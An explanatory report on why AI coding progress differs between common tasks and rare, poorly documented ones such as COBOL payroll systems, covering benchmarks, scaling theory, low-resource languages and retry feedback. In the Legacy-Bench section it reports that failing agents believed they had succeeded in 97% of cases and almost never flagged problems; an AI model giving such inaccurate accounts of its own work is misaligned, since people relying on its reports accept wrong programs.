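# How AI progress differs between routine and rare, poorly documented software tasks

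## What makes a software task routine, rare or poorly documented

Large language models are programs that learn to generate text by training on vast amounts of it. Much of that text is computer code, so the models can also write software, find bugs and translate code between programming languages. Their skill varies from task to task, and so does their rate of improvement. A routine task is a kind of work that appears often in public code and discussion, such as fixing a bug in a popular Python library. A rare task seldom appears there because of its language, tools or subject. Each kind of rare task matters little to the world at large, but there are so many kinds that together they make up a sizeable share of programmers' work. This collection of rare tasks is usually called the long tail.

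"Rare", "poorly documented" and "hard to check" are separate properties, and they cause trouble in different ways. People who discuss where AI lags often conflate them, which is understandable because old banking software tends to have all three.

### Three separate properties

The frequency of a kind of task in public code is the easiest of these to count. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) counted the public projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, in July 2025. There were 21.5 million in Python, 981,000 in the statistics language R, 22,200 in Racket, 2,900 in Gleam and 400 in MoonBit. These counts indicate how much material models can learn from, but not how much software is in use. Companies and governments still run billions of lines of COBOL, a business language from 1959, but *Spec2COBOLRot* (Espinasse, Khelladi and Acher,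 2026) notes that the owners rarely publish them. A task can also be rare for reasons other than its language, as with a Python driver for an obscure laboratory instrument.

A rarely used language can still be well documented. Gleam has few users, but Giagnorio and colleagues chose it partly because its documentation was good enough for them to learn the language from. Legacy software, meaning old software still in use, tends to be poorly documented. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) reports that the vast majority of old COBOL programs lack adequate comments, documentation or design specifications, and that the people who wrote them have often retired. Even a short legacy program can be hard to understand. *AgentModernize* (2026) describes one of 280 lines with thirteen interacting business rules, some of whose logic is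 buried in the exception-handling code. A competent reader can work out what each line of such a program does and still not know which effects its programmers intended.

Tasks also differ in how easy it is to notice mistakes. Some mistakes stop the program or fail a test, while others produce a plausible wrong number. Espinasse and colleagues found silent mistakes when they had an agent (a model that can run commands and read the results) rework clean COBOL programs to resemble old production code while keeping their behavior exactly the same. All of the reworked programs compiled and ran, but the output files matched the originals in only 5 of 9 runs, so running without errors is weak evidence that a program's behavior is unchanged. The agent had no step for comparing outputs as it worked, so the result doesn't measure how well it could do with one.

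Real tasks mix these properties. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Robert Grosse reported that Django, a popular Python framework for building websites, accepted new usernames ending in a line break. This happened because the symbol that marks the end of the text in Python's text patterns also matches just before a final line break. Grosse also gave the fix, a one-line change to a stricter pair of symbols. This is about as favourable as a task gets, because the language is common, the ticket explains what the check is for, and a two-line test exposes the fault. But the faulty check had raised no error, and a test can expose that kind of fault only once somebody has stated the intended behaviour.

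Writing a new program in a little-used language with a full manual is a rare task, but the knowledge it requires is available and most mistakes show up when the program runs. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, tested agents in a similar setting, using four "esoteric" languages, which were invented as curiosities and are almost never used for work. The agents could run their drafts as often as they liked. GPT-5.4, on a high reasoning setting, solved 99.7% of the problems on average and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, while the weakest agent solved 11.3%. The problems were short exercises, such as sorting numbers, but rarity alone did not stop the best agents from solving them.

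Changing an overtime rule in a COBOL payroll system is unfavourable on every property. The 14 real payroll programs that Espinasse and colleagues examined, all from one application, range from 360 to 28,387 lines, and programmers often patch code like this for decades without updating its documentation to match. A wrong change may produce a payslip that looks normal.

Two other mixed cases matter because they involve common programming languages. The first is a company's private Python code. MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025) quotes the researcher Alex Gu saying that every company's code is "kind of different and unique", so a model writes plausible code that calls functions that don't exist or breaks the company's own coding rules. A call to a missing function causes an error as soon as the line runs, but a broken coding rule may go unnoticed for years. The second is a race condition, a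 fault that appears only when two parts of a program run in an unlucky order. Textbooks cover race conditions thoroughly, but a program with one can still pass its tests a thousand times before it fails.

### How models learn to code, and how agents work

Models acquire coding skill in two main stages. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token more likely. Patterns that occur often get many more of these adjustments than patterns that occur once. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts whole tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For code, the score usually comes from running tests, so this stage depends on checkable tasks, whose results a computer can test automatically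 and reliably.

Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba whose training data includes GitHub code in 370 programming languages. To create training tasks, the team planted bugs in existing projects, keeping a bug only if it made the project's tests fail and undoing it fixed the failure. This produced about 800,000 checkable tasks "spanning over nine programming languages". The method doesn't work on projects without tests. So how common a language is most directly affects pretraining, while how easily errors can be detected most directly affects reinforcement learning. Knowledge that nobody wrote down is missing from the pretraining data and is also hard to score in reinforcement learning.

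An agent can do more than its model has learned, because it works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains OpenAI's version. The software around the model, called the harness, sends it the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a command that lists files. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back, repeating this until the model replies with a final message. An agent can therefore open the manual of a language that was scarce in its training data, run a draft, read the error and try again. This helps much less when there is no manual and a wrong draft runs without an error.

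### Benchmarks, pass rates and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built theirs from problem reports in popular Python projects. The model gets a report and the project's code and writes a change, which counts as a success if the relevant tests then pass. The pass rate is the share of tasks on which a model succeeds, though the conditions vary more than the shared name suggests. Giagnorio and colleagues allow one attempt per task, a measure known as pass@1. Sharma and colleagues allow three submissions, and one of them must pass all six hidden tests. (Some other benchmarks report the share of individual tests passed, which is easier to score well on.)

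Benchmarks also become less informative as they saturate. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are near the highest it seems to allow and so close together that chance could explain the differences. The paper's saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by its standard error, roughly the gap expected from chance. The index is 1 when the models tie, 0.37 when the gap is one standard error and 0.02 when it is two. By this measure, nearly half of 60 well-known benchmarks were saturated.

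If the top models are bunched together at a low score, Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation rather than saturation, since a later model may still break away. If every model scores 20% on a test of rare work, for example, 20% is not necessarily the limit. A saturated test of routine work can also hide further progress. Sharma and colleagues list scores for their six agents on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection of SWE-bench tasks. Those scores are within 6.6 points of each other, while the same agents are 88.4 points apart on the esoteric languages.

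A time horizon tries to avoid the ceiling by measuring task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from a research organisation that tests what models can do on their own, defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in skilled human time, at which an agent would succeed half the time. For most tasks METR times skilled people at the work, and for the rest it relies on experts' estimates or on times from quality checks of the task. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve. In one common form,

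p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^a)

where p is the chance of success, t the human time, h the horizon and a the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, p is one half.

The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent runs, and an agent won't necessarily succeed on every task of that length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third and always failed on another third, so length isn't all that makes a task hard. METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January but still calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The tasks are also self-contained, well specified and mostly possible to score automatically, so results on them are weak evidence of how an agent would handle the payroll change.

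### Why "improves faster" depends on the scale

Suppose that over a year a model's pass rate rises from 80% to 95% on routine tasks and from 20% to 45% on rare ones. On which kind of task did the model improve faster?

| Scale | Routine, 80% to 95% | Rare, 20% to 45% | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 15 | 25 | Rare |
| Share of errors removed | 75% | 31% | Routine |
| Log-odds | 1.56 | 1.19 | Routine |

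Failures drop from 20% to 5% on routine tasks and from 80% to 55% on rare tasks. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures. For routine tasks, that ratio rises from 4 to 19, a factor of 4.75, so the log-odds rise by 1.56. For the same gain, success on rare tasks would have had to reach 54% rather than 45%. Whether rare tasks are catching up also depends on the scale, because the gap in success rates shrinks from 60 percentage points to 50, while the gap in log-odds widens from 2.77 to 3.15.

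The right scale depends on the purpose. Percentage points are useful for counting how many tasks no longer need a person, if the tasks cost about the same. The remaining errors matter more when deciding whether to stop checking each result. Log-odds are useful because, unlike percentage points, they have no limit as a rate approaches 0% or 100%.

Gregory Lewis raised a more basic problem in August 2026, arguing that AI capability has no scale with equal units. On a thermometer, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as the step from 20 to 30. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but a ten-point gain near the bottom needn't be the same improvement as one near the top. The standard statistical remedy treats the log-odds of success as the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, so one more unit of ability adds the same log-odds on every task.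 Lewis objects that some benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones far more sharply than others, and that the units are no longer equal once the method allows for this. Even a perfect fit would measure success at answering the benchmark's questions, which is only loosely related to the skill that people care about.

Time horizons have the advantage of being measured in real units, but equal gains in minutes probably aren't equal gains in capability. Lewis notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability rose in proportion to minutes, that single update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone would accept.

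Many comparisons remain meaningful whatever scale is used for capability. One is the ranking of two models on the same tasks under the same conditions. Others use quantities with their own units, such as money and usage, which *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends along with comparing sample outputs side by side. Calendar time also works. If rare tasks reach an 80% pass rate eighteen months after routine ones, the delay is eighteen months on any theory of capability, though it can be attributed to rarity only if the two sets of tasks are otherwise about equally hard. A claim that holds in percentage points, errors removed and log-odds is safer than one that depends on a particular scale.

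### Lasting lag or late arrival

Delays are worth measuring because two views of rare work predict different delays. On one view, general progress doesn't supply what rare work lacks. The examples are missing from the training data, there are few tests to practise against, and retired programmers hold some of the knowledge in memory. The gap should then persist while performance on routine work approaches its ceiling, unless somebody makes a special effort to close it.

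The other view is that models become capable of rare tasks later but then improve at them quickly. Debugging and reading a manual are general skills, so scores on rare tasks should follow much the same curve as scores on routine ones, some months later. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, supports this view. It found that a single general dimension dominates the scores on 39 benchmarks, because models tend to improve on many of them at once. METR also found similar exponential trends in other domains, starting from different levels.

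However, this evidence comes mostly from tasks that can be written down and scored, where late arrival is most plausible. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when their work was judged as a whole rather than by automatic tests. Both views accept that AI is behind on rare work today, so a single set of scores can't decide between them. Deciding would require testing successive generations of models on the same rare tasks. The answer could well differ between kinds of rare work, such as a Gleam program and a COBOL payroll system.

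## How the frequency of a skill in training data affects success

Whether AI only reaches rare tasks later or lags on them permanently depends partly on how many examples the training data contains. A model needs some number of examples to learn a skill, so rarer skills require more training data. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed a simple model of this relationship in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* to explain why language models' average error falls so smoothly as developers add data and computing power, even though particular abilities often seem to appear suddenly.

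### The quantization model

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" proposes that a model learns separate units, or quanta. Each is a fact or skill that the model either has or lacks, such as continuing a numbered list. Some quanta help with prediction more often than others, and the paper proposes that training picks up the most useful ones first. It also proposes that the frequencies with which they help follow a power law, so a few are needed constantly and a great many hardly ever.

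Rank the skills from most to least used. The share of training samples in which skill number k helps is then

p_k = c / k^(α+1)

where α sets how steeply the frequencies fall and c makes the shares add up to one. A training set of D samples contains about D × p_k examples of the skill. If the model needs a fixed number of examples, τ, it learns the skill once D × p_k reaches τ, so the data required is

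D_k = τ / p_k

Suppose a model needs 1,000 examples to learn a skill. It needs ten billion training samples if one in ten million uses the skill, and a trillion if one in a billion does. If two skills require the same number of examples, one that is a hundred times rarer needs a hundred times as much data, unless the model can learn part of it from another skill.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), a model twice as large has room for twice as many skills. A skill that is a hundred times rarer sits lower in the frequency ranking by a factor of 100^(1/(α+1)). Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 on Pythia, a family of open language models, so the factor is about 70.

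As models grow, the most common skills stop improving because the model already has them, while a rare skill appears only at a certain scale. Average error is a poor guide to how many skills a model has gained. With α at 0.083, a model trained on ten times the data learns about eight times as many skills, but its avoidable error falls by only 16% because the new skills are rarely needed.

The same formula is consistent with both views of rare work, depending on whether the supply of training data keeps growing. If developers tripled their training data every year, AI systems would learn a skill a hundred times rarer about 4.2 years later. If the supply of fresh examples stopped growing, they might never learn it. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) rederives the model for limited data and assumes that repeated passes over the same text create no new rare skills. COBOL code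 that its owners keep private isn't included in the count of training examples.

Most programming tasks need many skills at once. A program in Gleam, for example, needs loops, sorting and error handling, which a model can learn from other languages, plus Gleam's own syntax. One wrong piece usually breaks a program, so a model can fail because it lacks the rarest skill, even if it has all the others. A model that fails may therefore be only one or two skills short of success.

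### Where the model is an idealisation

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on data designed to fit it. They trained small networks on 500 puzzles, some of which appeared much more often than others. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. The networks learned each puzzle fairly abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while their average error fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but it doesn't show that language models learn this way.

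The evidence from real models is thinner. The researchers grouped the smallest Pythia model's predictions by the skill they seemed to involve and measured how quickly group size fell from the largest group to the smallest. The exponent was about 1.24, against a predicted 1.08, with an uncertainty they estimated at 0.2 or more. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) also cites experiments in which the error followed a smooth power law although the data contained no explicit one, so a power law in the error doesn't establish that there is one in the data.

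Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything comes in discrete units. On most of the tokens they inspected, performance improved gradually as models got larger. This could mean that many small skills contribute to each prediction, or that learning is gradual.

For rare software work, a more important weakness is that the quantization model treats skills as independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises it for leaving out how skills build on one another. Someone who can debug in five programming languages already has some of the skills needed to debug in a sixth. If the same is true of language models, the hundredfold rule overstates how much training a new language requires. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast error falls with longer training.

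*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) trained small networks of different widths on sets of tasks, some with more uneven frequencies than others. When the frequencies fell off steeply, the wider networks used part of their extra capacity to learn finer detail of the most common tasks before learning the rarer ones. AI can therefore keep improving at routine work before it improves at rare work.

### Facts in the long tail

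The link between frequency and success is easiest to check for facts, because researchers can count how often a fact appears in the training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each trivia question, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around ten thousand.

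People who could read the relevant text did best on the rarest questions, which suggests that these questions were, if anything, easier, and that difficulty does not explain models' lower accuracy on them. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had previously had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that those documents had caused the higher accuracy.

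Larger models did better on rare facts, but slowly. Accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 documents rose with the logarithm of model size, and Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that matching people would take over a quintillion parameters, millions of times BLOOM's 176 billion. (Their introduction gives the milder figure of a quadrillion.)

Later work has found that models need fewer examples than the document counts imply. When Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of their "relevant" documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) gives this kind of overcounting as a possible reason learning looked so slow. The same paper planted invented facts in the training data of small models and found that accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off near 1,000. In a similar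 experiment, *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) found that models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer, and that recall climbed between about 10 and 100 exposures.

These results are consistent with a soft threshold in the tens or hundreds. Frequency isn't the only factor, though. The models in *LMEnt* (2025) learned some facts that had ten mentions or fewer and forgot some that had over a thousand.

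The second change is that rarity now hurts the leading models more through recall than through storage. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and found that the leading ones had stored nearly all of them but often couldn't recall them. Letting a model reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts it had stored but couldn't recall directly, with the largest gains in difficult cases such as rare facts. The extrapolation to a quintillion parameters therefore now looks wrong, at least for facts that appear on Wikipedia. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes one way rarity can impair recall, citing work in which popular facts crowd out less popular ones.

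### Languages with little public code

Does code behave like trivia? Giagnorio and colleagues gave four models the same short programming exercises in nine languages, without any tools. The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B and Qwen 3 32B, which came out between May 2024 and April 2025 and are old by now. The training data of the two OpenAI models ends in October 2023 and that of Qwen 2.5 Coder in March 2024, when GitHub held only 560 Gleam projects and seven in MoonBit. (Alibaba hasn't published a date for Qwen 3.)

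The models averaged 79% on Python and Java, 62% on five less common languages and 9% on Gleam and MoonBit. Averaging their scores by language, with each exercise counting equally, gives a more interesting pattern:

| Language | GitHub projects, July 2025 | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 83% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 74% |
| R | 981,000 | 61% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 69% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 58% |
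| Julia | 81,000 | 69% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 54% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 7% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 10% |

Java has about 230 times as many projects as Julia but scores only five points higher. Between Gleam and Racket, an eightfold increase in projects comes with a 47-point gain. This pattern is roughly consistent with a soft threshold, above which extra examples help much less. Other factors seem to matter more above that threshold. Lua, for example, beat R in 11 of 12 comparisons with half as many projects, and Giagnorio and colleagues suggest this may be because Lua looks more like Python.

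The exercises were easy, though, which makes the models look better at the less common languages than they are. On the hardest of the three sets, GPT-4o's pass rate was 78% in Python and 32% in Racket. No model got above about 1% in Gleam or MoonBit. Most of the problems the models solved in those two languages were trivial, like computing the volume of a cube, where the line that works in Java also works in MoonBit.

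The failures were mostly syntax errors. These made up about two-thirds of the wrong answers in Gleam and MoonBit for GPT-4o, the best of the four models on these languages, and as many as 90% for o3-mini in Gleam. In most of the other languages, the share was below 10%. The models could generally work out what the program should do but couldn't write code the compiler would accept.

*Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on Cangjie, a language released in 2024 for apps on Huawei's HarmonyOS, using 248 exercises translated by hand from Python. Without help, GPT-5 solved 4.8% of them and the best model, Kimi-K2, solved 15.3%. Over four-fifths of the failed programs contained syntax from another language, such as Python-style loops.

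Model makers evidently include different amounts of Cangjie in their training data. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Cangjie versions of many of the same exercises. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released within two months of GPT-5, solved 45% with no help. The prompts differed, so the two models' figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that a language that is rare on GitHub needn't be equally rare in every model's training data.

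### Borrowing from related languages

The hundredfold rule does not always hold, because models can also learn a skill from examples of related skills. Suppose one skill appears 10,000 times in the training data and another appears 100 times. If close relatives of the second skill appear 100,000 times, and each is worth a twentieth of a direct example, the second skill has the equivalent of 5,100 examples. The gap then shrinks from a factor of 100 to about two.

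Nobody has measured how well training data in other languages substitutes for data in rare languages in general, but two studies from December 2025 show that data in one language can improve a model's performance in another. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained small models either on the same 64 billion tokens of one language twice or on 64 billion tokens each of two languages. For Java, adding C# cut the prediction error by about 20% compared with repeating the Java data. Six of the seven languages tested gained from being paired with any of the others, but Python did slightly worse in most pairings. All seven languages are common, so the study doesn't show how much a rare language would gain.

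Yun, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Language Boundaries*, come closer to testing rare skills. They gave StarCoderBase, an open model from 2023, extra training on 1,500 pieces of Java or Python code paired with descriptions, then tested it on Kotlin, Swift, Haskell and AppleScript. Compared with the untuned model, scores rose by 6–20% for describing code and 5–18% for finding it. Part of that gain may come from practice at the task rather than from the language. Clearer evidence that the language matters is that Kotlin and Swift gained more from training on Java, which they resemble, while AppleScript gained more from Python. Neither task involved writing a program, where wrongly borrowing from another language does the most damage.

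A model that borrows from a similar language can carry over the wrong syntax along with the program's logic. In one of Cheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 solved 64% of the function-length exercises when given a description and a short summary of Cangjie's grammar, but 44.5% when it also had a correct Python solution to translate. The share of programs that compiled fell by about as much, so the Python solution seems to have led the model to use Python's syntax.

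### How far a manual replaces examples

A model that lacks training examples can sometimes use reference material instead. Kandpal and colleagues found that when models were given a paragraph containing the answer to a factual question, they did better on rare questions than on common ones, as people did. For a programming language, the equivalent of that paragraph is the manual.

A short text in the prompt can greatly improve a model's performance. Adding Cheng and colleagues' grammar summary, which is 2,146 tokens long, or perhaps three or four pages, raised GPT-5's score from 4.8% to 50.4%. No plausible set of training examples would achieve that gain with so little text. Automatic searches of the Cangjie manual and of public Cangjie code helped less, with scores of 26% and 34% respectively. One reason is that a model has to know what to look for. On one exercise, the search returned pages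 about lists when the task needed string slicing, and the model then called a function that Cangjie doesn't have.

With the summary in place, the most common error became a call to a missing or misused library function. A summary of a few pages can describe a language's grammar, but it is too short to cover the library.

Models do better when they can run code as well as read the documentation, because the compiler corrects their wrong guesses about how the language works. Shen and colleagues let models browse the documentation, try out snippets and submit drafts to a set of public tests, for up to 15 turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 45% to 82%. Qwen3-Max scored 74% with all of these tools and 54% when it could only read the documentation, which was barely better than searching the manual repeatedly.

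The quality of the model matters too. As an agent with the manual and a compiler, GPT-5 solved 67% of Cheng and colleagues' tasks. The weaker models they tried as agents solved 19–32%, which was worse than the same models managed with the grammar summary alone. Agents are also expensive. Ten separate drafts from GPT-5 with the summary included a correct one for 96% of the function-length exercises, against 85% for a single agent run, at about an eighth of the tokens. (This only helps if there are tests to pick out the correct draft.)

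Reading helped the older models in Giagnorio and colleagues' study much less. Neither worked examples nor extracts from the documentation raised any of them above about 2% on the hard Gleam exercises or 12% on the hard MoonBit ones. More training on the little public code available worked considerably better.

*SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides contrasting evidence from 22 tasks in which agents had to build complete programs in MoonBit from published standards, including a reader for zip files and a parser for the C language. Each program takes 1,000 to 10,000 lines of code, which the paper estimates would take an experienced developer weeks or months to write. GPT-5.3-Codex finished 19 of the 22, Claude Opus 4.6 finished 15 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, finished 10. Between them, GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 solved everything except the JavaScript standard.

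This result is far above the 1% on hard MoonBit exercises, and it suggests that AI ability arrives late rather than lagging permanently, at least in new languages with good tools. But several things changed at once. The agents were newer, and more MoonBit code was online by 2026. The agents also had a compiler, a tenth of the tests and permission to search the web, and they could resubmit until the hidden tests passed, which ordinary work seldom allows. The tools alone weren't enough, since six other models, most of them cheaper or open, each solved at most two of the six easiest tasks with the same setup.

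The programs were also unusual only in the language used to write them. Zip readers and C parsers exist in many languages, and public standards define their behaviour down to the corner cases. An agent could apply widely available knowledge of the problem in an uncommon language, as Sharma and colleagues' agents did when they wrote sorting programs and other short exercises in esoteric languages. The strongest agents' remaining failures were on very large or intricate specifications, which would probably be hard in Python as well. We can't infer from these results how the same agents would do when both the language and the problem are rare, as with a payroll system whose rules exist only in its code.

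### Rare knowledge inside a popular framework

Widely used software can also have rarely used functions. Ruby on Rails is one of the best-known frameworks for building websites, with two decades of public code behind it, but programmers use some of its many functions far more than others. In September 2026, *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) reported how often models choose the right function. The study set 21 small tasks on an existing Rails application and ran each three times. An ideal solution to each task would use a particular Rails function, though a hand-written replacement can also pass the hidden checks.

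Claude Fable 5.1 solved the task in 92% of runs and recalled the intended function unprompted in 41%. In another 14%, it found the function in output it saw while working. In the rest, it passed over the function or wrote its own version. Earlier models recalled the function unprompted in 8% to 35% of runs. Claude Opus 5 had the same pass rate as Fable 5.1 and recalled the function in 32% of runs. That is a difference of six runs, which is weak evidence of a real gap with only 21 tasks.

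One of the missed functions, `quote_column_name`, is nearly as old as the database layer of Rails, so newness doesn't explain the misses. Its documentation has always been public, yet no model before Fable 5.1 had mentioned the function unprompted. Documentation is of limited use here because an agent that can write a working replacement gets no error that would prompt it to look for the function.

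The pass rate shows almost none of this. Two models tie at 92%, and Kryukov and Petrov say the tasks are starting to leave little room for higher scores, yet recall of the less familiar parts of Rails is still below half. Whoever maintains the application inherits extra code that duplicates something the framework already does. It isn't clear whether the models never learned these functions or learned them but failed to think of them, as happened with the Wikipedia facts. Asking each model what the relevant function does before giving it the task would help distinguish these explanations.

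## Why tasks with visible errors improve faster

The agents that overlooked Rails functions got no error message. Agents do get one on many other tasks, and it can make up for a lot of missing knowledge.

### Feedback in training and in use

Feedback matters both when a developer trains a model and when an agent uses it. In reinforcement learning, the model typically attempts the same task several times and learns from the differences in score. If every attempt gets the same failing score, the model learns little. The scores also have to be right, because when a wrong program passes the tests, training makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

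A model's weights don't change while it is being used, so what an agent learns from an error helps only with the current task unless the agent writes it down.

A model can get feedback on a task in training but not in use. A developer could pay experts to write correct solutions and thorough tests for a thousand COBOL tasks, then train a model on them. An agent that later does similar work at a bank won't have those tests, so it has to get the program right without that feedback or build its own checks.

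### How much retrying helps

A small formula shows how much noticing failures is worth in use. It is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, the agent notices a failed attempt with probability d, and it tries again whenever it notices. The overall chance of success, S, is the chance of succeeding now plus the chance of failing, noticing and succeeding later:

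S = p + (1 − p) × d × S

which gives

S = p / (1 − (1 − p)d)

With p = 0.4, an agent that notices 90% of its failures eventually succeeds on 87% of tasks. An agent that notices only 10% succeeds on 43%, compared with 40% if it never checked. It would have to get 86% of tasks right on the first try to reach 87% overall.

The formula assumes that the agent can retry forever, that it never throws away a correct answer, and that every attempt has the same chance of success regardless of what happened before. The last assumption could be wrong in either direction. An error message often makes the next attempt better, but a model that misunderstands a task may keep repeating the same mistake.

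Visible errors don't make progress faster in this formula, though. They only provide a head start:

| Share of failures noticed | Success if p = 40% | Success if p = 60% | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 63% | 20 |
| 50% | 57% | 75% | 18 |
| 90% | 87% | 94% | 7 |

A better model gains the most percentage points on tasks where errors are hardest to see. Its gain in log-odds is 0.81 in every row, because the odds of success are p/(1 − p) multiplied by 1/(1 − d), and the second factor doesn't depend on the model's first-try skill. Tasks with silent errors would then follow the same curve as the others, but later, as the late-arrival view holds.

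Tasks with visible errors can improve faster on the log-odds scale only if something else changes. Training might raise p more quickly on tasks that a computer can score, or newer models might make better use of each retry. There is some evidence for the second. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) relays OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, where models must work out what a compiled program does without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 55.9% of the challenges in one attempt and 68.7% within four, while GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% and 99.2%.

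If every challenge were equally hard and every attempt independent, Sol should have solved about 96% of the challenges within four attempts. It solved far fewer, so its failures must have clustered on challenges it could rarely or never solve. With three more attempts, Sol solved 29% of the challenges it had failed at first, while Astra solved 93% of those it had failed. Astra, the newer model, left about a quarter as many challenges unsolved as Sol after one attempt, and about 1/39 as many after four. Its lead in percentage points was nearly the same in both cases (32 and 31) because its score after four attempts was close to 100%. Retries seem to help a model more when it is already close to a solution.

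### Legacy-Bench

The fullest test of agents on old business software is *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026), from Factory, which sells a coding agent called Droid. It has hundreds of tasks in six language families. COBOL accounts for 46% of the tasks, Java 7 (released in 2011) for 32%, BASIC for 6%, and Fortran, assembly language and C89 (the 1989 C standard) for 5% each.

Each task gives the agent a written instruction and a sealed-off environment containing the program and its data. The agent can compile and run the code as often as it likes. It succeeds if its work passes tests that it can't see. One of the COBOL tasks concerns the fees that railways pay for using each other's wagons. The agent has to debug four modules, write a fifth and produce three output files with fixed-width fields, all in a character encoding that IBM designed for mainframes.

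In Factory's *Legacy Bench* (2026), 12 combinations of model and agent scored between 16.9% (Droid with Kimi K2.5) and 42.5% (Droid with GPT-5.3-Codex). According to Tchourakov and colleagues, the same frontier models score above 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

Agents succeeded at fixing bugs about twice as often as at implementing something new, and at implementing something new about twice as often as at migrating a program to another language. They did best at fixing bugs in Java 7. Tchourakov and colleagues attribute this to the way Java programs stop with a message that lists the function calls leading up to the fault. Agents did worst at fixing bugs in COBOL, where a wrong field definition or an arithmetic mistake typically yields a program that runs and prints plausible output.

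In one payroll task, the agent calculated a health deduction of $275 instead of $125, which also made the totals that depended on it wrong. Of the 29 hidden tests, 24 passed, and the agent saw none of the five failures. If a developer had written only the 24 tests that passed, reinforcement learning using those tests would have rewarded the $275 deduction.

Most of the other failures were also near misses. Agents commonly handled only the usual cases. For example, one program decoded five of the seven required special characters. Some agents had the right logic but used the wrong format, which can be just as bad on a mainframe because the next program may reject a record that is one byte short.

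In 97% of failures, the agent believed it had solved the task. Agents that failed almost never gave up or reported a problem, so anyone who relied on their reports would have accepted nearly every wrong program. The figure doesn't mean that agents notice only 3% of their mistakes, because a mistake that an agent notices and repairs ends in a success and isn't counted. In the retry formula, every final failure is an unnoticed one, whether d is 0.1 or 0.9.

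We could measure d better by counting the errors that agents made and corrected, separately for COBOL and Java, but Factory doesn't give those counts. Its comparison of agents offers a weak clue. Droid forces the model to compile, run and verify its work, and Tchourakov and colleagues credit this for its lead over the model makers' own agents, which was between 0.6 and 3.1 percentage points on the same model. Forcing a model to run the program can't help much if running it seldom reveals the error, which might explain why the lead is small. But differences this small could also be chance. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, beat the newer GPT-5.4 when both ran in Droid but lost to it in OpenAI's own agent.

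Factory has a commercial interest in showing that old software is hard and that Droid handles it best. The write-up also contradicts itself on COBOL. It describes agents' ability to fix and write COBOL as close to zero and says migrations rarely work, yet it gives GPT-5.3-Codex an overall COBOL score of 34.8%. The scores by language are probably safer to use than the remarks about kinds of task within a language.

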